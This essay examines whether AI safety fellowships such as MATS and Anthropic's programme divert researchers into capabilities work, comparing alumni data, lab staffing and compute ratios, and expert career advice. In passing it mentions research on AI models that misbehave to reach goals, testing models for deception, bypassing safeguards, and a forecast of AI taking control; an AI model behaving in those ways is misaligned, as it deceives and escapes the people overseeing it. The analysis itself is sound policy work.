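| MATS call for applications, summer 2026 | Alumni, number not given | About 80% | No figure |

The 1.4% in the alumni survey represents one person. MATS originally reported 7%, or five people, but two of them hadn't finished the programme by the survey's cut-off date and two others replied late. Including those two late replies gives three people out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers that figure misleading because several other alumni also replied late and would still be missing from it.

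Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment. The third worked at an incubator on start-ups intended to improve AI safety, which many people wouldn't call capabilities work. Respondents classified their own jobs, and most of those on labs' safety teams chose "alignment/control". The survey therefore doesn't show how many alumni worked at frontier labs, or how many on safety teams were doing mixed work such as RLHF.

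Only 72 of roughly 157 alumni (46%) replied. An alumnus who has moved to a capabilities team may be reluctant to tell a safety programme about it, and one who is unemployed may not want to fill in a form about career success. If 15 of the 85 or so who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the true share would be about 10%. Even if the 72 had been a random sample, finding one capabilities worker among them would be consistent with a true share of up to about 7%.

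The estimate from the 647 profiles doesn't depend on who chose to reply. It excludes people on labs' safety teams, so it comes closer to measuring diversion. But the researcher produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and judging each job without a formal definition of safety work. Some of the roughly 30 people may work in security or policy, which would make 4.5% too high for capabilities work. The figure could also be too low for technical fellowships, because the nine programmes include some for policy researchers and journalists, who are less likely to become lab engineers. In the extreme case, if all 30 or so had come from the 218 MATS fellows in the dataset, the MATS rate would be more than 13%.

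### The 8 to 1 figure

In 2026, a commenter on Bergal's article gave a less flattering number for MATS. The commenter, who presumably works there because they called MATS's graduates "our alumni", wrote that career data collected over time show eight graduates in safety roles for each one in capabilities. They didn't give the number of people, the date of the data or the definition of either role.

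The alumni survey implies that 56 alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, counting independent researchers as safety workers. If MATS is right that about 80% of alumni now work in safety, a ratio of 8 to 1 would put another 10% in capabilities. That would be roughly 45 of the 446 fellows MATS counted in its first four years.

Several things could explain the gap between the two ratios. Alumni in capabilities jobs may have been less likely to answer the survey. Later groups of fellows may have gone into capabilities more often. Alumni may also have changed jobs since 2024, which a survey taken soon after a fellowship would miss. For example, a survey in 2017 would have recorded Dario Amodei as a safety researcher.

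The 8 to 1 figure is probably the better guide, despite the missing details. It is more recent and seems to be based on tracking people over time, and someone at MATS would have little reason to make the programme look worse. MATS said in 2024 that it was identifying where each alumnus worked, mostly from public information, and would publish the results separately. The figure may come from that work, in which case it would also include people who did not answer the survey.

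Neither ratio supports the claim that most safety-trained people end up in capabilities work, at least among those who come through MATS. But 10% is large enough to matter if those people are unusually good engineers, and neither ratio measures their ability.

### Aiming for a lab's safety team and missing

MATS followed up 18 of the 36 people who had stayed on after the main programme in 2024, about five months after they finished. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did, although one person had taken a technical job outside safety at a lab. Three of the 18 had no job or other paid position, including at least one who had been aiming for a lab.

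Eighteen people are too few to establish a rate, but the follow-up suggests how fellows could move into capabilities work without losing interest in safety. Fellows worried about vacancies at top labs that asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Some listed technical jobs in capabilities or general engineering among their preferred next steps. A fellow who can't get a safety job may take an engineering job at the same lab, expecting to transfer later, and a lab with more vacancies outside its safety teams will hire more people this way.

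Lab safety teams have grown since then. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, and that organisations with money to hire still couldn't find enough people who met their standards. They especially wanted people who could soon manage others, because some managers already had 10 to 20 people reporting to them. So safety teams can be short of researchers even when there is a surplus of applicants. Someone who has completed a fellowship may not meet a safety team's standards but may have learned enough about training and testing models to be useful elsewhere in the lab.

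Fellowships seem to make people more employable. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 54% had got past the first round of interviews for a job since leaving the programme. Asked how MATS had helped with these applications, 49% of alumni mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned credentials that employers recognise, neither of which is specific to safety work.

### A fellowship run by a lab

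The most direct route into a lab is the lab's own fellowship. Anthropic reports that more than 40% of the first group in its Fellows Program later joined the company full-time, and that many others took full-time safety jobs elsewhere. More than 80% of the group produced papers, on subjects such as AI models that misbehave to achieve their goals and quick defences against attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

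This is strong evidence that the programme works as a recruitment route for Anthropic, but weak evidence that it diverts researchers into capabilities work. The company doesn't say which teams the recruits joined. Fellows spend four months on safety research with Anthropic's staff, so many probably continued that work. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of the group. The programme has since expanded, and the first fellows may have been easier to place than later ones.

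The programme may help Anthropic hire more careful people than it otherwise would, since Anthropic looks for applicants who want to reduce catastrophic risks. It also sees the fellows work for four months, which should reveal more about their motives than a culture interview does.

### Would they have gone into AI anyway?

In 2023, MATS replied to critics who thought programmes like its own fed talent into capabilities research. It argued mainly that most of its fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. The typical fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates.

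If that is right, MATS may have reduced the number of people doing capabilities work. Suppose that after a fellowship, 80 out of 100 people work in safety and 10 in capabilities. If 50 of the 100 would have done capabilities work without the programme, it reduced that number by 40. If only 5 would have, it increased the number by 5. The fellows' careers after the programme are the same in both cases, so surveying alumni can't show which one is true.

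MATS inferred what people would have done from what they had studied, which is a rough guide. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, studied at Cambridge and expected to go into finance. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street before spending a year on AI safety internships and then joining Anthropic. He didn't come through MATS, but he is an example of a mathematically talented student who could easily have ended up outside AI. One MATS alumnus wrote in the 2024 survey that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Another, who had already been a machine learning engineer, thought that staying in that job might have made them a better engineer.

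The share of undergraduates has also doubled since MATS wrote its reply, and younger people's plans are generally less settled. The argument fits Anthropic's programme less well, because Anthropic doesn't require machine learning experience. Successful fellows have come from fields such as physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

"AI or machine learning" is also a broad category. In the same reply, MATS guessed that one extra safety researcher was worth five to ten capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation". If so, a fellow who would have worked on image generators but instead joins a frontier lab's pretraining team has moved into much more consequential capabilities work, even though both jobs are in machine learning.

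### Selecting people who care

In its reply, MATS also described how it selects for concern about AI risk. It advertised mainly through AI safety groups and job boards, expected applicants to know the basic arguments, and paid much less than a typical fellow could earn as an industry intern.

The low pay works like Ana's choice in the recruitment example. MATS cut its stipend from $50 an hour to $40 in 2023, and then to $30 after 85% of alumni said in a survey that they would accept that amount. It made the cuts partly to fund more fellows. Kidd also argued that a programme trying to avoid people who mainly want money should pay less than a technology internship.

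Anthropic's programme is a weaker test of this kind. It offers American fellows $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, while MATS's autumn 2026 programme offered $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Anthropic's fellows also have a good chance of a job at a company whose staff have become rich.

Even a programme that selects only worried people fits the diversion hypothesis if it sends some of them to capabilities teams. Selection matters more for the composition hypothesis, because it makes a lab's recruits from these programmes more likely to be worried than its other recruits.

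### A better comparison

The best available test would compare people who narrowly got into a fellowship with people who narrowly missed out. The two groups should have similar abilities and motives, so later differences in their careers would mostly reflect the fellowship. When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. It now accepts about 5%, so there should be plenty of near misses to study. Researchers could find most people's jobs from public profiles rather than surveys, and check again every year.

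Such a study would show whether fellowships increase the number of people who join frontier labs and which teams they join, but not what happens to the candidates whom fellows displace.

### Counting the founders

Head counts also give every alumnus the same weight, although one person like Ruth could matter more than dozens of ordinary engineers. A commenter on Bergal's article suggested that earlier efforts to recruit people to work on catastrophic risks had contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter argued that these efforts have probably done much more harm than good if those companies are included. A survey of 72 alumni would almost certainly miss the one person in several thousand who starts a frontier lab.

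Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who blames these efforts for the labs must also credit them with the wider movement of people who have spent years trying to understand the danger. Even with that credit, he thought it plausible, though not obvious, that the efforts had done more harm than good. Bergal found the criticism unpersuasive. She doubts the labs' founders sped up AI enough to deprive the world of much useful preparation time, and thinks today's programmes can add little to an industry that already attracts so much money and talent.

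Her second point is stronger than her first, but it doesn't settle whether the early recruits did more harm than good. She also has a stake in the answer because she funds these programmes. However, she argues that many people now joining Anthropic's safety teams, or other large safety organisations, would do more good by starting organisations that train and recruit others.

Habryka suggested judging each programme by whether it mostly sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that test, a fellowship that leads to Apollo Research looks better than one that leads to Anthropic, even if fellows from both end up testing models for deception.

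## Counting safety staff against capabilities staff

How much a programme helps depends partly on how many people already do safety and capabilities work, even if it sends eight people into safety for each one it sends into capabilities. Adding 80 safety researchers matters more in a field of 1,000 than in one of 100,000. Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of either group.

### Counting the whole field

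The most detailed count of people working on AI safety dates from September 2025. Its author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each employed, counting two half-time researchers as one. The total was about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The author's estimate for 2022 was 400, which implies growth of about 40% a year.

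The count covers people at organisations known for safety work. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that many academics do safety work without calling it that, and that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The list also left out many Chinese groups. Other errors made the count too high. An employee of a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 people guessed that only a quarter of them worked on the risks of very advanced AI. One organisation appears twice in the technical list, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. The true total is probably higher than 1,100, mainly because of the academics.

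There is no matching count of capabilities researchers. The closest figure is Zeki Data's count of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. That is about 34 people for each of the roughly 620 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. This ratio is only a rough guide, because Zeki's figure includes the companies' own safety researchers and leaves out capabilities researchers everywhere else.

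### Counting staff at the labs

The 2025 count found only 90 technical safety researchers at frontier labs. It was based on the labs' research agendas and output, and covered only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. It therefore misses anyone who works on safety some of the time, and anyone whose work the lab keeps private.

In the March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people responsible for making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, puts the total at roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It also mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and DeepMind together have about 170.

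| Lab | Technical safety FTEs, 2025 field count | Safety staff, March 2026 (Mentat) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | About 170 with Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | About 170 with Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 |
| Meta | 5 | Not counted |
| xAI | Not counted | 2 or 3 |

OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers in six months. Most of the difference is probably because the counts include different kinds of staff. Mentat points out that nobody has defined a "safety" role for the 2026 figure, which could include alignment researchers, people who attack models to find weaknesses, staff who deal with abusive users, and policy advisers.

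The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, so it overstates how far capabilities staff outnumber safety staff. Dividing the other roughly 10,600 people by 373 gives 28 to 1, but many of them sell software or run offices. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If 30% of existing staff had such jobs, the ratio would be about 20 to 1, and excluding lawyers, accountants and recruiters would lower it further. Reclassifying mixed work such as RLHF could change the ratio just as much.

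These figures go out of date quickly. At its present size, Anthropic would need about 180 safety staff to match the 3.4% average. Departures can change a lab's ratio even faster. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024).

Counting publications avoids the problem of job titles but has worse problems. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used an AI model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind by their titles. By this count, the safety share had fallen at Anthropic since 2023 and risen at OpenAI. But a reader noticed that the analysis had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place many of its safety posts appear. Others explained that labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, so the count leaves out most capabilities work.

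A count of staff also leaves out the AI systems that now do research with them. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's own estimate of how much of that work Claude directs. If capabilities teams use more AI labour per person than safety teams do, safety's share of a lab's research labour is smaller than its share of the staff.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

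Safety research needs computing power, or compute, as well as staff, so how a lab divides its compute between safety and capabilities work is a second measure of what it puts into safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report this division. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company thinks compute is one of the easiest parts of AI research for outsiders to verify. An auditor can check which programs ran on which chips, but headcounts are harder to verify because a lab can call any job a safety job.

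OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team's goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years (Shapira, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, July 2023). The pledge was for "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

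A person familiar with the team's work said OpenAI never made clear whether it was promising 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, according to Quartz. The words "to date" also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that supplied 100 units of computing a year and OpenAI's total then doubled every year, 20 units a year would be 20% of the total in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. Five units a year would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

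Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never allocated the compute it had promised the team, and that the team got much less through the ordinary budget, which managers reviewed each quarter. Quartz reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, folding its work into the company's wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

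A headcount would not have shown most of this. The team's members did safety research until the team broke up, so they would have counted fully towards OpenAI's ratio of safety to capabilities staff, however little compute they had.

Anthropic has since estimated that safety work used 6% of its own AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). If the rest went to capabilities work, the ratio of capabilities to safety compute was about 16 to 1. One week may not be typical, and Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety, though it says it plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. A low share of compute also doesn't necessarily mean few safety staff, because reading a model's answers for signs of deception takes far less computing power than training the model.

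OpenAI's more recent figure of 20% refers to its new safety monitoring, which the company said in August 2026 had added about that much to its compute costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring may prevent serious harm, but it isn't research into how to align future models. If OpenAI counted it as safety compute and Anthropic counted only research, OpenAI could appear to spend a larger share on safety while doing less safety research.

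*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests an independently audited disclosure that would list classifiers, the models that screen for harmful use, separately from other research. In its example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers. The ratio of capabilities research to other research is 16 to 1, or 8 to 1 if classifiers are counted with the other research.

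### When new recruits improve the ratio

People who defend training programmes against the diversion hypothesis often point out that the safety field is so small that a few recruits can make a large difference. One commenter imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a programme then trained 1,000 people and, on a very pessimistic assumption, half of them went into capabilities, there would be 10,500 capabilities researchers and 1,500 safety researchers, and the ratio would improve to 7 to 1.

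To see when this works, call the existing numbers C and S, and the numbers the programme adds dC and dS. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls if

(C + dC) / (S + dS) < C / S

Multiplying both sides by S and by (S + dS), then subtracting CS from each, leaves

S × dC < C × dS

Dividing both sides by CS gives the condition:

dS / S > dC / C

The ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff improves whenever the safety group grows by a larger percentage than the capabilities group. In the example, the safety group grows by 50% and the capabilities group by 5%.

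This test is very easy to pass. If 900 of the 1,000 trainees went into capabilities and only 100 into safety, the ratio would still improve slightly, to 9.9 to 1. To improve the ratio, a programme needs to send more than one trainee in 11 into safety if the field starts at 10 to 1, and more than one in 35 if it starts at 34 to 1. The more capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers, the larger the share of its trainees a programme can send into capabilities while still improving the ratio.

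The condition works only if dC and dS measure changes that the programme caused, so someone who would have worked in capabilities anyway adds nothing to dC. Someone who leaves safety research for a pretraining job lowers S and raises C, which always makes the ratio worse.

The AI safety field grew about 40% a year, much more slowly than research and engineering staff at OpenAI and Anthropic did by Zeki's estimates, so safety researchers probably became scarcer relative to those labs' research staff. Anthropic's alignment science team may be an exception. Ryan Kidd said it was tripling each year, though his figure and Zeki's may not cover the same period.

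### How many capabilities researchers does one safety researcher offset?

A better ratio isn't necessarily a safer world. With k as the break-even ratio, a programme reduces risk if

dC < k × dS

The condition for improving the ratio has the same form, with C/S in place of k. Anyone who treats a better ratio as proof of lower risk is therefore assuming that k equals the current ratio, which is 10 if there are ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher and 34 if there are 34. The two numbers need not match, although the assumption is somewhat reasonable because people in a small field can still choose among important problems that nobody has tried.

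In 2023, MATS valued a median fellow working on safety at five to ten median capabilities researchers, partly because it thought safety had more easy problems left to solve. It thought a group of fellows was very unlikely to produce even one to five median capabilities researchers, and by its estimate a single safety researcher from the same group would make up for all of them.

In 2026, the commenter who had reported the ratio of 8 to 1 among MATS alumni thought k was probably closer to 100, though 10 "isn't crazy", but gave no calculation for the higher figure.

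Whether k is 10 or 100 hardly matters for MATS itself. The programme produces eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, and those eight offset 80 capabilities researchers if k is 10 and 800 if k is 100. It would do net harm only if k were below one-eighth, meaning that one capabilities researcher did more damage than eight safety researchers could prevent.

The choice of k matters far more for a lab. If a new lab hired at the rough 20-to-1 ratio of the four labs in Olson's count, and none of its hires would otherwise have worked on AI, it would increase risk with k at 10 and reduce it with k at 100.

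A value of 100 is hard to accept in practice, because it implies that a programme could send 98 of every 99 people it trained to capabilities teams and still make the world safer. Few funders of safety training would continue if that happened, which suggests that they don't believe the number is that high, or don't think a single number can describe such different people and projects.

### If speed matters more than the ratio

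If the number of capabilities researchers doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 and the number of safety researchers doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the ratio stays the same but powerful AI arrives sooner. Twice as many safety researchers can run more experiments at once, but they can't always speed up experiments that depend on earlier results, or make a parliament pass laws twice as fast.

A simple formula can include this:

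risk ∝ C^a / S^b

The exponent a measures how strongly risk rises with capabilities staff, and b measures how strongly it falls with safety staff. For small changes in staffing, the break-even ratio k is (b/a) × (C/S). If a and b are equal, risk depends only on the ratio of capabilities staff to safety staff, and k is 10 in the commenter's example. If a is three times b, k falls to about 3.

Adding 500 people to each side passes this test comfortably, because it would increase risk only if a were more than about eight times b. Sending 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would increase risk even if a were only 11% larger than b. So the objection is weak against programmes that send most of their people into safety, but strong against the idea that almost any programme helps.

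If the whole industry is treated as one lab with a fixed amount of compute, the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress suggests that 5% more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by about 2.7%, or ten days a year. Changes in compute and AI assistance have had much larger effects, and Anthropic could have kept the same ratio of safety to capabilities staff throughout the doubling of pace that METR found.

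In September 2026, lab leaders Dario Amodei and Sam Altman publicly agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors. They think this delay would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the time to agree on stronger measures.

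There is also an economic model in which more safety research helps a great deal without any slowdown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a lab's compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capabilities research delays new abilities, but taking it from customers does not. In one version of the model, a lab moving at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts this to 51%. The best rule Gan tested, which also cut capabilities research, lowered the risk by no more than one further percentage point.

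If the model is right, the amount of safety research matters more than a modest delay, which supports people who care about the ratio of safety to capabilities staff. But the model assumes that safety research reliably produces knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous, and people who want a slowdown often doubt this.

### When one recruit counts for dozens

The estimates of k describe median researchers, but people who come through selective programmes are probably above the median. In the same reply that gave its estimate, MATS wrote that mentors generally chose highly capable technical people. A fellow who then joins a pretraining team is likely to contribute more there than the typical capabilities researcher.

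Ruth, the invented senior researcher, does as much capabilities work as 30 average engineers. Suppose 90 people finish a fellowship, 80 go into safety and 10 into capabilities, and one of the 10 is as productive as Ruth. The capabilities group then does the work of 39 average engineers. If each safety researcher offsets the work of 10 average engineers (k = 10), the 80 safety researchers offset the work of 800, and the one very productive person makes little difference. If k is 0.4, they offset the work of only 32, so the programme is harmful overall, though it would have been useful if all 10 people in capabilities had been average engineers.

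When k is 10, only someone far more influential than Ruth, perhaps the founder of a frontier lab, could reverse the result. An average of a few hundred careers can easily miss someone that rare, and can also miss a safety researcher whose one good idea helps more than years of ordinary research.

### When safety work makes faster release possible

Some safety research also helps capabilities directly, as RLHF did. If each safety researcher did as much for capabilities as a full-time capabilities researcher, k would fall from 10 to 9, which would hardly matter. A lab might also use the safety it gains to move faster, which would be more serious.

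A lab might release each model as soon as it judges the risk of a disaster to be below 1%. If safety researchers find a way to halve the risk from any given model, the lab will release a model that would previously have been twice as risky. The public then gets a more capable system sooner, but faces the same 1% risk as before. If the lab also tends to underestimate risk in more capable models, the safety work increases the risk to the public, and k is negative.

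Gan's results suggest a similar problem. Within the simple rules Gan tested, a lab loses little by fixing its safety spending before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities. One reader went much further in a reply to Finke, arguing that the world would be slightly safer if frontier labs had no safety teams. The reader believed that these teams do nothing that could prevent human extinction, and that governments would be easier to persuade to shut the companies down without them.

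Safety research can delay a model's release as well as speed it up. Tests that uncover deception or dangerous abilities can give a lab reason to wait, while an easy fix for the same fault can bring the release forward. Staff who find problems and staff who fix them may work on the same team and count equally in every estimate of the ratio, even though they can have opposite effects on when a model is released. The fix may still be worth having if the lab would have released the model anyway.

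## The case for taking a capabilities job to build skills and standing

Some people on capabilities teams are there to build career capital, such as skills and contacts, and plan to move into safety work later. If most of them make that move, a count of current safety and capabilities staff overstates how many worried researchers the labs have diverted, but if few do, planning to move later is one way researchers get diverted.

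### The argument, premise by premise

The career-capital argument has four premises:

1. Jobs at frontier labs teach scarce skills.
2. A junior employee adds little to capabilities.
3. The skills carry over to safety work.
4. The person will in fact switch.

The first premise is mostly true. 80,000 Hours ranks frontier companies among the best places to learn about AI and its risks, and points out that any fast-growing, high-performing team teaches people how to get things done. The best objection is that other employers teach many of the same skills. Nonprofits, universities and government institutes now do serious technical work, and companies that build products on existing models need machine learning engineers too. Only a frontier lab can teach someone to manage a very large training run, but 80,000 Hours thinks scaling up models probably speeds up dangerous AI more than any other work.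 So the skills people can learn only at a lab are often the most harmful to practise.

To quantify the second premise, an anonymous expert consulted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add a six-thousandth to the field. But most of those authors were not building frontier models. If only 1,000 people were, one more would add a thousandth. Another expert objected that a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress, and people who get offers from frontier labs are more likely than most to join that group. Even so, an ordinary recruit has a small effect. By the formula for software progress used earlier, one more engineer in a lab of 1,000 speeds up the lab's progress by about five hours a year.

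The expert who gave the NeurIPS figure added that the reasoning doesn't apply to big actors such as labs and funders. That exception matters for anyone who advises thousands of people on their careers, because the adviser is responsible for their total contribution, even though each person's may be negligible.

On the third premise, the same expert expected that work on robustness, security and continuous learning, which may look like capabilities research today, would prove essential to safety. Safety organisations also want people with these skills. Benjamin Todd told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that METR had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. He said it needed engineers who could earn huge salaries in capabilities work.

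Some lab jobs teach much less that is useful for safety. One expert singled out raising money for a lab and publicising its results, which can do a lot for capabilities without teaching skills that a safety team needs. A lab job can also count against a candidate, because governments and independent evaluators may distrust someone who would have to assess a company while still owning shares in it. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Anyone who signed would not have been free to criticise the company, even if working there had given them the skills to judge it.

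The fourth premise is the weakest. One of the experts warned of staying in a comfortable capabilities job, "continually getting promoted", and never getting round to the most important safety work. Pay packages often reward people for staying, especially in the first few years, and colleagues may change a person's mind about the danger. Supporters answer that people can prepare for these pressures by saving money, keeping friends outside the company and deciding beforehand when to leave. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), Todd suggested writing down such commitments and sharing them with friends who will be blunt. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has published figures on how many people who join capabilities teams with this plan ever switch to safety work.

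### How likely does the switch have to be?

We can see how much depends on the fourth premise by using the earlier invented values of 100 points of good a year for an average safety researcher and 10 points of harm for an average capabilities engineer. We assume that Leo has ten years in which his work can affect how AI turns out and, to keep the sum simple, leave out whoever would otherwise have taken his jobs.

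If Leo goes straight into safety, he does 1,000 points of good. If he spends two years on capabilities first and this makes him 50% better at safety work, he does 20 points of harm and then 1,200 points of good, for a net total of 1,180. If he starts in capabilities and never switches, he does 100 points of harm. Starting in capabilities is better than going straight into safety only if he is at least 86% likely to switch.

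Now suppose no safety team would hire Leo today and he would otherwise write hospital software, which has no effect on AI risk. An 8% chance of later switching to safety work would then justify the capabilities job. If a capabilities engineer did as much harm each year as a safety researcher did good, Leo would need a 50% chance.

The argument is therefore much stronger for people who cannot yet get a safety job than for people who can. Someone with a safety offer would give up two years of safety work (200 points), a loss ten times as large as the harm they would do in the capabilities job.

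### What eleven experts advised

80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities. It chose people it considered well informed and knew to disagree, and published the 11 replies it received, leaving out the names. The replies show the range of informed opinion but not which view is most common. Because they are anonymous, readers also can't tell which of the experts had worked at labs.

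Three experts were firmly opposed. One argued that humanity would probably destroy itself if it built general AI before learning to control it, so the harm of hastening general AI outweighed any benefit from influencing colleagues. This expert made an exception for research that a careful team kept strictly private. Another told readers to work for companies that neither push the frontier nor publish their advances. The third thought each talented person who chose safety over capabilities would speed up safety work and slow capabilities work.

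Four other experts accepted career capital as a good reason to take at least some capabilities jobs. One thought that, for a junior employee, the skills gained would probably do more good than the work did harm, even if capabilities research was fairly harmful. A second would recommend a capabilities job for learning, but only to someone who stayed in touch with people worried about AI and kept reading about the risks. This expert would also support taking a job to lobby from inside, but only if the job was very senior.

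The expert who gave the most detailed reply advised against work on the main obstacles to general AI, such as making large models cheaper to train, unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards. A career benefit was not enough. But the expert thought students could choose whatever project would teach them most, since very few student projects end up mattering. This is probably the most useful advice of the eleven, because a person can use it to accept the career-capital argument for some jobs and reject it for others.

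### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours used these replies in its June 2023 review of lab careers, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, which concluded "it's complicated". In May 2024 it decided to revise the review, both because events had made it more worried about frontier companies and because it wanted to explain why it still thought some people should take these jobs. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and then lost the struggle that followed, several senior safety staff had resigned, and the agreements silencing former employees had become public. 80,000 Hours published the new version on 30 August 2024.

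| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "It's complicated" | "It's complicated" |
| Capabilities jobs | Many, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good | Avoid most jobs not aimed at reducing risk, unless the company seems clearly a force for good |
| Career capital | Probably the largest effect of the job for someone starting out | Still very valuable, but with new warnings about conflicts of interest and pay that is hard to give up |
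| Influence on the lab | One of three main advantages | Probably not a big reason to take a job |

80,000 Hours kept the same verdict but made its advice stricter. In 2023, it had reserved its strongest warning for a few kinds of work, such as marketing, fundraising and making training more efficient. In 2024, it extended that warning to most research and engineering that makes models more powerful, and to business jobs generally.

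It addressed the career-capital argument in a note. It was wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, and it generally advised building skills elsewhere. But it thought a total ban on doing some harm as part of a plan to do more good would be too dogmatic. Later edits were small, and included an account of OpenAI's efforts to end its nonprofit's direct control and a link to Joe Carlsmith's essay.

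Speaking to The Cognitive Revolution in May 2026, Todd still said the answer was complicated, but he put more weight on the risk of self-deception. He said people should be suspicious when they conclude that their most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. He wanted anyone who joined a lab to have a concrete strategy and a reason it had to be carried out there. "Building career capital" is too vague to meet that standard unless the person can say which skills they need and what they will use them for.

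### Mowshowitz's narrower exception

In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, told Rob Wiblin that the organisation's guidelines were "very wrong". He thought it reasonable to take a safety job at a lab after checking that it involved real safety work and wouldn't end up advancing capabilities. But he called it indefensible for anyone who shares his view of the danger to build frontier models at OpenAI or DeepMind for career capital or influence.

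His main reason was that very few people directly advance the most dangerous capabilities. He guessed there were hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands, and urged listeners not to join them. He said people who needed experience with AI could get it in many other places. He didn't think people who took capabilities jobs were bad, but he thought they must see the world differently.

Mowshowitz's view is hard to rebut when a person has a good alternative, but it is less convincing for someone who has tried and failed to get relevant experience elsewhere, because he assumes that other jobs can teach the skills safety teams want. His rule also depends on distinguishing real safety work from capabilities work, which is difficult for jobs such as improving RLHF.

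### Ellen's case against promoting lab jobs

Mowshowitz would allow safety jobs at labs, but Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that even these do more harm than good. He gave four reasons:

- Safety researchers can't keep up with engineers who make models more complex and connect them to more of the world.
- Their methods help companies turn models into products, and their findings about dangerous abilities can give other researchers ideas.
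- Competition changes what companies want, and managers can order staff to do work they never signed up for.
- A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, win over politicians and sell its products.

For the third reason, Ellen repeated a rumour, which he said he couldn't confirm, that Google managers had made DeepMind safety researchers spend some of their time preparing the Gemini model for release. The fourth reason is a version of the diversion hypothesis, in which genuine safety researchers attract others into capabilities work.

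Derek Shiller asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. He argued that capabilities researchers would take the dangers more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. Safety staff could also learn what was happening inside, be ready if the company's politics changed, and expose reckless behaviour. Ellen replied that whistleblowing was the deciding point for him. If employees blew the whistle, their presence might be good on balance, but he saw little sign that they would.

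Ellen also objected to 80,000 Hours' job board. In May 2023 he had complained privately that it listed OpenAI and Anthropic jobs that had little connection to safety, including IT support, product management and writing prompts for customers. The board described its listings as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, and applicants could click through to the company without seeing a warning.

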